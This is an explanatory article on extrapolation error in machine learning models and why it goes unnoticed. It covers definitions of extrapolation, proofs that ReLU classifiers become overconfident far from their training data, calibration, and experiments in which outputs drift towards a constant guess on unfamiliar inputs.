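# Extrapolation error in deployed machine learning models and why it often goes unnoticed

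## What extrapolation error is, and what it means for one to go unnoticed

Extrapolation error is the error a machine learning model makes on inputs in a region where its training data hardly constrain what the answer should be. A model computes an output for any input of the right format, so it will produce a diagnosis for a kind of patient absent from its training records, or a forecast for a storm stronger than any in them, and the output may look normal. Such errors are usually systematic, meaning that similar inputs give errors in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel over many cases. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points to recent examples in weather forecasting, protein science, river flood prediction and large language models.

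### Models, tests and confidence

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training means running an algorithm that adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs come close to the labels of a set of examples. A label is the correct answer or true outcome for a case, which someone can use to check an output. The examples are the training data, and the population of cases they come from is the training distribution. The population of cases the model is used on is the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

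Developers usually hold out a random sample of their examples from training. The model's score on this held-out test set estimates how well it will do on new cases, provided they come from the same distribution as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the test as a guarantee about average performance on that distribution only, so a good score doesn't guarantee good performance on any other.

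Many models also report a confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer being right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the population. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of them had almost the same calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that the training data lacked.

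### A straight line through a curve

To see the problem in a very small model, suppose that the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error is x − 1/6. The variance of y over this range is 4/45 and the line's mean squared error is 1/180, so the line explains 1 − 1/16 of the variance, or about 94%, which makes it a good model by the usual standard. Its typical (root mean square) error is 0.075.

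| x | True value | Line's prediction | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | −2.17 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | −6.17 |

Between 0 and 1, the line runs partly above the curve and partly below it, and its errors average to zero. Beyond 1, the line falls below the curve by x² − x + 1/6, which is always positive there and grows with x, so averaging predictions doesn't cancel the errors. The average of a thousand predictions near x = 3 would be very stable but too low.

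A held-out test cannot reveal this. The line will explain about 94% of the variance on fresh inputs between 0 and 1, however many the tester draws. If the truth instead followed x² up to 1 and then continued as y = x, the training data, the line and the test score would all be the same, but at x = 3 the line would miss by only 1/6.

Political scientists met the same difficulty when they used historical data to answer "what if" questions. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) proved that conclusions farther from the data can depend more on the choice of model. If two models agree near the centre of the data, they can differ at a new point by at most (L₁ + L₂) times its distance from that centre, where L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply each model can change. This is only an upper bound, so the models may still agree far from the data. King and Zeng also show that a margin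 of error is poor protection. In their illustration, a line and a quadratic curve fit the data equally well. The line's confidence interval widens away from the data, as it should, but the curve still leaves it because the interval is calculated on the assumption that a line is the right shape.

Neural networks are far more flexible than a line, so their behaviour outside the data is harder to predict. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the held-out test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary test score did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated versions. When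 models with equally good test scores differ like this on other inputs, the training data did not determine the right answer for those inputs. But models can also make similar predictions where the data do not determine the answer. Fifty straight lines fitted to fifty large samples between 0 and 1 would give nearly the same wrong prediction at x = 3.

### Three definitions of extrapolation

If a model has one input variable and was trained on values from 0 to 1, a value of 3 is clearly outside the training range. Deployed models may have dozens or thousands of input variables, and researchers disagree about what "outside" means in that case.

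One geometric definition counts a prediction as extrapolation when the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, such as a line segment for one input variable or a polygon for two. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls a prediction inside the hull interpolation, and uses "hyperpolation" for new points that vary in a direction in which the data did not vary at all. Checking against the hull can catch cases that checking one variable at a time would miss. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) imagine a clinical model whose training patients are aged 25 to 60, but whose Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient lies outside the hull, even though the patient's age and ethnicity are each within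 the range of the training data.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition is of little use for modern data. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi published in 1988 about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull of the training points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. Each small colour image in the CIFAR collection consists of 3,072 numbers, which gives a threshold more than 450 digits long, and the training set holds 50,000 images. These figures only indicate scale, because the theorem concerns uniform points and the limit of large d. Still, the new point comes from the same distribution as the training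 points, so a model can be extrapolating by the hull definition without any distribution shift.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether the hull is more meaningful inside a network, which compresses each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is supposed to capture the image's content. Their network's embeddings had 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these at random, about 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers still do well on such test sets, so the researchers concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy.

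Political scientists had an earlier version of this argument after King and Zeng proposed the hull as a practical warning test. *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008) reported simulations in which their diagnostics raised false alarms when there were many variables relative to the number of data points. King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that a test based on the data is still the better guide when the true shape of the relation is uncertain, as it usually is.

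Yousefzadeh and Cao make a similar objection to the 2021 paper. They accept that models extrapolate constantly but say that the extent still matters. In tables of records, which have far fewer dimensions than images, some test cases fall inside the hull and others outside: 52% lay outside it in a census dataset on income, 54% in a dataset on financial risk, and about 15% in a set of more than a million health records of veterans with HIV. They then measured how far outside each case lay and in which variables. One veteran, fairly typical of those outside, had a kidney filtration rate of 5, which indicates severe kidney disease, while the nearest point of the hull had a rate of 88. A model would have to judge this man from much healthier patients. They analyzed only the data, so the percentages are not error rates, and they note that a point outside the hull need not come from a different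 distribution. But a doctor would want to know about a gap this large before relying on the model's output, and a yes-or-no answer about the hull would hide it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) gave a second reply in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the 128-number last layer of several image classifiers to eight or even four numbers without losing accuracy. Most test images did lie inside the hull in that smaller space, but even there, accuracy had no obvious relation to hull membership. It did relate to how close the images were to training examples.

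That result favours a definition by density, under which a model extrapolates where training examples are sparse. The hull can enclose regions with little or no data, as *Everything all at once* (2025) notes in a discussion of exposure to pesticides, and the density definition counts predictions there as extrapolation. For example, if a model learned only from patients under 20 and over 70, a 45-year-old is well inside its hull but far from any training example. Engelke and colleagues, who use this notion, write that flexible models do well where training data are dense and behave arbitrarily where information is missing, because such models assume almost nothing about how the data arose.

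Density is also a flawed measure, because distance from the data matters only if the answer changes over that distance. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as inference outside the support of the inputs, roughly the region where data can occur. They draw the line there because outside the support, the data cannot determine the answer without a further assumption. This leads them to a third definition, which measures extrapolation by the gap between the highest and lowest answers that the data and a stated assumption allow. If the true answer depends on only one variable, the gap can be zero even when a new case is far from all the data in every other variable.

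In the straight-line example, the slope of x² runs from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1. If we assume the slope stays within those limits everywhere, as Pfister and Bühlmann do in the simplest version of their method, then a curve that has the value 1 at x = 1 must have a value between 1 and 5 at x = 3. The true value, 9, is outside that range because the slope of x² keeps rising. If we instead assume the slope keeps changing at the rate it shows inside the data, which is always exactly 2, the upper and lower limits meet at 9. The two results differ only because of the assumption, and data between 0 and 1 can't show which assumption is right.

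Extrapolation is best understood in the third way, as giving an output for an input in a region where the training data hardly constrain the right answer. This definition includes empty regions in the middle of the training data's convex hull and excludes distant points where the data still constrain the answer. It also explains why a good test score offers no reassurance, which definitions based on geometry or density alone do not. But nobody can tell whether an input requires extrapolation in this sense without assuming something about the true relationship between inputs and outputs. In practice, researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as distance from the training data or whether the input comes from a new camera or a different hospital.

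### Other ways for a model to be wrong

Random error comes from chance and from facts missing from the input, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes. It makes some predictions too high and others too low, and a held-out test measures its size correctly.

Extrapolation error also differs from error caused by a change in the relation between input and correct answer. A house-price model trained on data from before a boom goes wrong on ordinary houses because the correct price for the same house has changed. The training data constrained the answer for those houses, but they are now out of date. Extrapolation error appears in its purest form under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Not every covariate shift produces it, though. A hospital's model may lose no accuracy as patients grow older on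 average if the training data included many old people. In real deployments the inputs and the relation often change together, and telling the causes apart requires labels.

In a deliberate attack, someone searches for inputs on which a particular model fails. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, analysed a simple network and computed a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error. The same shift hardly affected another network with the same design and equal test accuracy. Extrapolation error can occur without an attacker, because ordinary variation in the world is enough to cause it.

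### The problem as stated in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early discussion of why such errors matter for safety, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that under distribution shift, machine learning systems may perform badly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". The systems' accuracy can fall without their confidence falling. Some of the researchers had seen this in their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings performed very poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in the wrong transcription. They also warned of a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect.

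"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also warns that safety checks that rely on trained models, such as one that judges whether a robot's route is clear, "may fail silently and unpredictably" on data unlike their training data. If the check and the model it guards learned from the same examples, one unfamiliar input can cause both to fail.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model on a new distribution to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. In their view, the main practical obstacle is that developers have many labels during training but few or none once the model is in use. One popular workaround relies on the covariate shift assumption, which they call untestable.

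### Unnoticed by whom

A silent failure is a wrong output that raises no error message, low-confidence flag or alarm. An error is best described as unnoticed when nobody who can act on it knows about it. A nurse may see that a risk score makes no sense for one group of patients and work around it, but the error continues if nobody who can correct or withdraw the model finds out. A silent failure can be noticed within a day if someone compares the outputs with what happened. Time to detection is the time from the start of a systematic error until someone who can act on it learns of it.

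Sometimes a model's own decision makes it impossible to compare its prediction with the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank has only selective labels, which are labels that exist only for some cases because the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The harm from a delay in noticing errors depends on the stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong output can do in a given use and whether anyone can undo it.

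Unnoticed errors are hard to study because they leave no record. A register of known incidents contains only errors that someone detected, so an average time to detection calculated from it leaves out errors not yet detected. The kind of evidence therefore matters more than usual. A proof can establish what a class of models must do far from its training data, but not how often deployed models get there. In a controlled experiment, researchers know the right answers and can count errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they choose the inputs. Observation of systems in use covers real inputs, but depends on labels that may arrive late or only for some cases. Surveys record what people say about their checking, which may differ from what they do. Accident investigations reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but they begin only after the harm was large enough to prompt one.

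## What can be proved about a network's output far from its training data

The straight line in the earlier example has two adjustable numbers, so its prediction at x = 3 is easy to work out. A neural network may have billions, but for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common family, it is still possible to prove what happens far from the training data. In the best-known result, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class if its input moves far enough in almost any direction.

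### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The ReLU activation function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For a given input, some units are on, meaning that their sum is positive, and the rest are off. Units that are on pass their sums along unchanged, and the others contribute nothing. As long as the same units stay on, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. Here V is a table of slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input variable, and a is a list of constants.

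The pattern changes only where some unit's sum crosses zero. For a given pattern, each unit restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Hein and colleagues note that networks with the other usual parts of an image network, such as convolutions, skip connections and pooling, also divide their inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides.

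The two-unit network ½·max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½) approximates the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. It matches the curve at 0, ½ and 1 and is off by at most 1/16 in between. Beyond x = 1 both units are active, so the output rises at a constant slope of 1.5 and reaches 4 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. More units would give shorter pieces between 0 and 1, but the slope of the last piece could at best reach the curve's slope at x = 1, which is 2. A network of a thousand units that matched the curve at evenly spaced points would still predict only about 5 at x = 3.

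A ray is the set of inputs αx for a fixed x and a growing factor α. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region that extends to infinity. From there on, a single linear formula gives every output.

### Why confidence rises to 100%

A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where gap is the leading score minus the other.

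In the ray's last region, every score changes at a constant rate as α grows. If one class has a higher slope along the ray than all the others, its lead grows without limit and its probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V in any region, that is, the same slope in every input variable. They consider this condition very weak, and if it fails in some region, the conclusion fails only for rays that end there. The excluded directions are those along which two leading classes tie exactly, and a direction picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

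Suppose a model has one input, x, and two classes, A and B, with scores 2x − 1 and x. A's score minus B's is x − 1.

| x | Score of A | Score of B | Confidence in A | Confidence after dividing both scores by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 88% | 60% |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 11 | 21 | 11 | 99.995% | 88% |
| 51 | 101 | 51 | about 100% | 99.995% |

If all the training inputs lay between 0 and 2, this model would be at most 73% confident in either class on any of them, and its confidence would be highest on inputs outside that range.

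The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration. Developers divide all scores by a constant, the temperature, which they choose on held-out data. With a temperature of 5, the gap becomes (x − 1)/5, so the model reaches 99.995% confidence at x = 51 instead of x = 11. A higher temperature moves that point further out, but no finite temperature removes it. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option, under which a model withholds low-confidence answers, cannot catch these inputs either.

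The theorem implies that high confidence far from the training data is not evidence that the model's choice of class A is correct, because the confidence would rise in the same way if the true class were B. The choice is still correct if class A covers all large values of x.

### One variable out of range, and several networks at once

Multiplying every variable by the same factor is an unusual way for an input to leave the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that confidence again tends to 1 when only one variable grows, provided that in the final region every class score depends on that variable and no two scores have the same slope with respect to it. This is closer to what happens in tables of records, where, for example, a body weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large while the rest of the patient's record is ordinary.

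*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the overconfidence theorem to networks that predict a patient's condition from a brain scan and a future date, with time as the variable that grows. In tests on synthetic and real data, predictions had already reached their limiting form at practical horizons, such as a few years past the time points supplied to the model.

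Ulmer and Cinà also considered ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Under a similar condition, they proved that four common uncertainty scores settle at a fixed value as one variable grows. They conclude that such scores cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs, but the proof shows only that the scores stop responding to distance. The fixed value could still indicate high uncertainty. For example, if half the networks become certain of A and the other half certain of B, their average stays at 50%. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the fixed value depends on disagreement, though on a toy dataset they saw less of the problem in an ensemble trained to have diverse members. On real health records, however, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà had already found in *Trust Issues* (2020) that almost none of the uncertainty techniques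 they tried could convincingly flag unfamiliar groups of patients.

### Models that become unsure far away

Whether confidence rises far from the training data depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues prove that it falls in radial basis function networks, where each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Each bump is e^(−γr²), where r is the distance from its centre and γ sets how narrow it is. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the scores are too, and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

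The proof also shows that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once an input's squared distance to the nearest training example exceeds (1/γ)·ln(A/ln(1 + Kε)), where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of about 2.5 is enough to keep the confidence between 49% and 51%. A check for low confidence would flag such inputs, although the network has learned nothing about them.

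Hein and colleagues called getting the same guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein (2019) found one solution in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. They kept a ReLU classifier but added two density estimates, one for the training images and one for a large collection of other images. The final probability of each class is a weighted average of the classifier's probability and 1/K, where K is the number of classes and the weights depend on how the two densities compare at the input. The density for the other images is built from wider bell curves, so it is much higher than the training density far from the data, and every class probability tends to 1/K. The averaging changes the classifier's confidence but never its choice of class.

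*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the single best set of weights in the last layer with a spread of plausible ones. The gap between two classes' scores still grows with distance from the training data, but so does the uncertainty about the gap, which keeps confidence below 100% when there are only two classes. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that confidence settles at a constant that need not be close to 50%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that in a ReLU classifier this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

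### Training a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training alone, using a method they call adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each batch of training images was noise, made from random or shuffled pixels and then blurred. For each noise image, an algorithm searched similar images for the one on which the network was most confident, and training then pushed the network's output for that image towards equal probabilities for every class. They tested ACET on networks trained to recognize ten kinds of object (from CIFAR-10) or the ten handwritten digits, so equal probabilities would mean a confidence of 10%.

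| Network trained on | Images shown | Mean confidence, standard training | Mean confidence, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Digits | Clothing | 65.4% | 23.9% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 75.2% |

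With this method, test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.9% to 8.4%, and confidence on familiar test images stayed at 95%. When the researchers trained on noise without the search, the CIFAR-10 network was properly unsure about ordinary noise but still 98.5% confident, on average, on noise that an algorithm had adjusted to raise its confidence.

The gains are large for images that look nothing like the training set and small or absent for those that resemble it. A network trained on digits still classifies most letters as digits with high confidence. This limits the remedy's practical value, because a deployed model is more likely to receive inputs that resemble its training data than images of pure noise.

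The theorem still applies after ACET training because the network still uses ReLUs. To measure how far away high confidence begins, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1 after standard training and 45.3 after ACET. For the digit network, it rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15, which is too large to matter in practice. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 after both standard training and ACET.

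### Predicted values continue in a straight line

A network that predicts a quantity has no softmax at the end, so its output is piecewise linear. Because there are finitely many pieces, the output eventually becomes linear, but this doesn't establish how soon or what the line looks like. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied both questions in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, for an idealized ReLU network with one hidden layer of infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. Along any ray, the slope of this network's output approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by an amount at most proportional to 1/t.

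In experiments, Xu and colleagues found that the predictions of ordinary networks became nearly linear just outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to those predictions always explained more than 99% of the variance, across different depths, widths and training settings. The networks did badly on targets that curve, including quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a kink at zero but is straight along every ray from the origin.

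Even for a linear function, the guarantee depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network learns such a function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs surround the origin in every direction. When they restricted some input variables to positive values, or held one constant, the errors outside the training data were much larger. A linear model needs less coverage because it cannot bend in the directions that the data leave out. The researchers connect this problem to misleading associations in training data. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and the network can extrapolate wrongly to them.

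People can supply a nonlinear relationship that a network would not extrapolate correctly on its own. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network has to learn that the pull weakens with the square of the distance, and a straight line can't continue that relationship beyond the training data. Xu and colleagues computed the gravitational term in advance and gave it to the network as an input. This added no new information, but it made the remaining task nearly linear, and the errors on unseen masses and distances fell. The gravitational formula serves the same purpose as Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption about slopes, which determined how far beyond the data they could draw conclusions.

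Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model is right outside its training distribution only if the formula it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. ReLU networks can represent exactly those functions made of straight pieces, so a network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the kink extrapolates with essentially no error. The data must also show every kink. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it was trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven. The criterion explains well where such networks succeed and fail far from the data. It is less useful for someone who needs a tolerable answer slightly outside the data, where a wrong formula may still be close.

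### Smoother units, flatter units and normalization

Many current networks do not use ReLUs. Transformers, the design behind most language models, commonly use the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. It multiplies a unit's sum by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that sum. The result is nearly equal to the sum when the sum is large and positive, and nearly zero when it is large and negative. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results also hold for the GELU.

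A GELU network can keep growing on both sides of its training range, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 such units on x² between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights drove the output up on the right, and the 30 with negative weights drove it up on the left. The outer slopes were 5.50 and −5.93. At x = 200 and x = −200 the network gave about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value is 40,000. They repeated the test with widths from 4 to 128 units, and 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight ended up positive, so the output returned to a constant on the left.

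But between −6 and 6, this network followed the parabola more closely than otherwise similar ReLU or sigmoid networks did, so the shape at infinity is a poor guide to the size of the error nearby. The experiment also measured predicted values with one input variable, not class confidence. If two class scores ended in straight lines with different slopes, softmax confidence would approach 100%, as it does with ReLUs, but Rocha and colleagues did not test this.

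The output of a network of sigmoid or tanh units levels off far from the training data, because each unit is flat on both sides. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that with one input variable, the output approaches a constant exponentially fast beyond the training interval. That constant may be far from the true value. In the test by Rocha and colleagues, the true value at the edge of the data was 9, but a sigmoid network's output settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

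Layer normalization has a similar effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so very large values cannot pass through. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks, averaging over their random starting weights. They showed that layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the output within a finite bound for every input, while some training sets lead to unbounded outputs without it. They then trained ordinary networks to predict a measure of protein structure, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On other proteins below that size, networks with and without normalization explained about 60% of the variance. On larger proteins, networks with normalization explained 50% and those without it explained 31%.

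Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded output can still be wrong, and that sometimes a trend should continue beyond the training data. Bounding the class scores also does little to limit a classifier's confidence. If two class scores must each lie between -5 and 5, they can still differby 10, which is enough for a softmax probability of 99.995%.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorem on confidence needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, when they clipped every pixel in the enlarged noise images to the valid range, networks with standard training were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

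The more serious limitation is that real unfamiliar inputs are rarely enlarged copies of familiar ones. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that pictures of a ray leaving the data mislead people about large image networks. These networks learn to respond to features that separate their classes. An unrelated image usually lacks those features, so it tends to produce weaker activity in the last layer, smaller gaps between scores and lower confidence. An enlarged image has the opposite effect. The researchers also trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and showed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

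Pearce and colleagues then measured how often a network's confidence fails to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained networks on one of five image collections and tested them on images from the other four. On average, the network was less confident about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than a randomly chosen familiar one 88.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and a perfect signal 100%. Of the missing 11.6 points, they attributed 4.2 to inputs in regions of high confidence beyond the training data, a figure that also includes the effect of overlapping classes. The other 7.4 came from unfamiliar images that the network had mapped to the same place as familiar ones. No correction that uses only the last layer can catch these, because the two kinds of image are indistinguishable by then.

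These figures come from largely unrelated collections and concern the ranking of inputs, not calibration, but they show that the mechanism in the theorem accounts for a minority of the failures in a standard test. Rocha and colleagues also acknowledge that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a cautious constant instead of diverging.

The theorem also gives no upper bound on how much an input must be scaled up before the network becomes nearly certain. In the experiments with standard training, the median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the network. The theorem doesn't show how often a deployed model receives inputs that far from its training data.

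## Experiments on classifiers and value estimates given unfamiliar inputs

The theorem on rising confidence applies to inputs that move ever farther from the training data in one direction. Experimenters usually test milder changes, such as blurred photographs, sketches or images from another hospital. On such inputs a classifier's average confidence often falls, but its accuracy usually falls much further, so it still makes many errors with high confidence.

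### Outputs drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured how networks' outputs change as inputs become less like the training data. They compared the outputs with the best constant guess, which is the output with the lowest average training error if a network had to give the same output for every input. The guess depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The experiments covered three:

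| Loss function | What the network predicts | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Probability of each class | Share of each class in the training labels |
| Mean squared error | Reward for choosing each class, or for abstaining | Average reward of each choice |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A quantity and its standard deviation | Average and standard deviation of the training labels |

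The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Some test sets contained artificially degraded images. Others contained inputs that differed naturally from the training data, such as sketches of the ImageNet classes, skin images from patients in other countries and reviews by other customers.

Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its items from the training items. The score is the average probability the classifier gave that the test items came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

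With all three loss functions, outputs came closer to the best constant guess as the score rose. Networks that predicted a standard deviation gave a larger one for stranger images, so the drift isn't just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

The score measures how easily a classifier can separate two collections, not how hard the new inputs are. For example, a test set of only red cars would score high against a training set with cars of every colour, even though the network had seen many red cars. Results on one test set are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, to amplify the shift.

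The best constant guess is cautious when the classes are about equally common, but confident when one class is much more common than the others. If 2% of the patients in a training set have a disease, the best constant guess is a 98% probability of being healthy. A classifier whose output moves towards this guess on unfamiliar patients will give them a high probability of being healthy, regardless of how many are ill.

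### Why the outputs drift

Each unit in a network has weights and a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. Kang and colleagues found that the weights of a trained network respond mainly to a few combinations of features that are common in the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of these combinations, so the part of the output that depends on the input shrinks from layer to layer. The biases, which are the same for every input, then determine most of the output.

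Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and 70% of its training labels are A. If the biases alone produce the best constant guess, A's score leads B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A familiar image of A adds a signal of 5 to that lead. The table shows what happens if each of four layers passes on only part of the signal it would pass on for a familiar image.

| Share of the signal each layer keeps | Signal after four layers | Confidence in A |
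|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 80% | 2.05 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 76% |
| 0% | 0 | 70% |

An input that loses a fifth of its signal at every layer still gets 95% confidence.

Kang and colleagues checked this explanation on networks trained on handwritten digits and on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the colour images, the signal in the later layers shrank. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the networks' output was close to the best constant guess. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches.

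Their proof covers an idealized case, a deep ReLU network trained in infinitely small steps. As such a network gets deeper and wider, each layer's weights come to respond almost only to one direction, and inputs without a component in that direction produce very small outputs. The researchers expect real unfamiliar inputs to lack that component, because training never adjusts the weights to respond to such inputs, but the proof doesn't establish this.

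The researchers also found exceptions. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, the signal grew and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant guess when the faces were blurred, but not when the researchers added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, so the errors all went in the same direction. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, and the noise added more of that texture.

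### How this fits with the proof of rising confidence

The theorem on rising confidence and the experiments change the input in different ways. Pearce and colleagues pointed out that enlarging an image strengthens a network's response to it, while an unrelated image of ordinary size usually produces a weaker response. The proof by Kang and colleagues also assumes a maximum input size, but the theorem sets no limit. So both results can hold for the same network.

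When a network predicts a quantity, Rocha and colleagues expect its outputs to continue in a straight line only if it has few input variables, no normalization layers and no limit on its output. They consider a drift towards a constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one. For example, if a river forecast drifted towards the average water level during an unprecedented flood, the number would look normal.

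Even when a model's outputs drift towards the constant guess, its confidence may not fall far enough. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary and heavily degraded images. They measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap is 30 percentage points.

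| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, degraded images | Calibration error, ordinary images | Calibration error, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 3.4 points | 32.3 points |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 3.2 points | 30.8 points |
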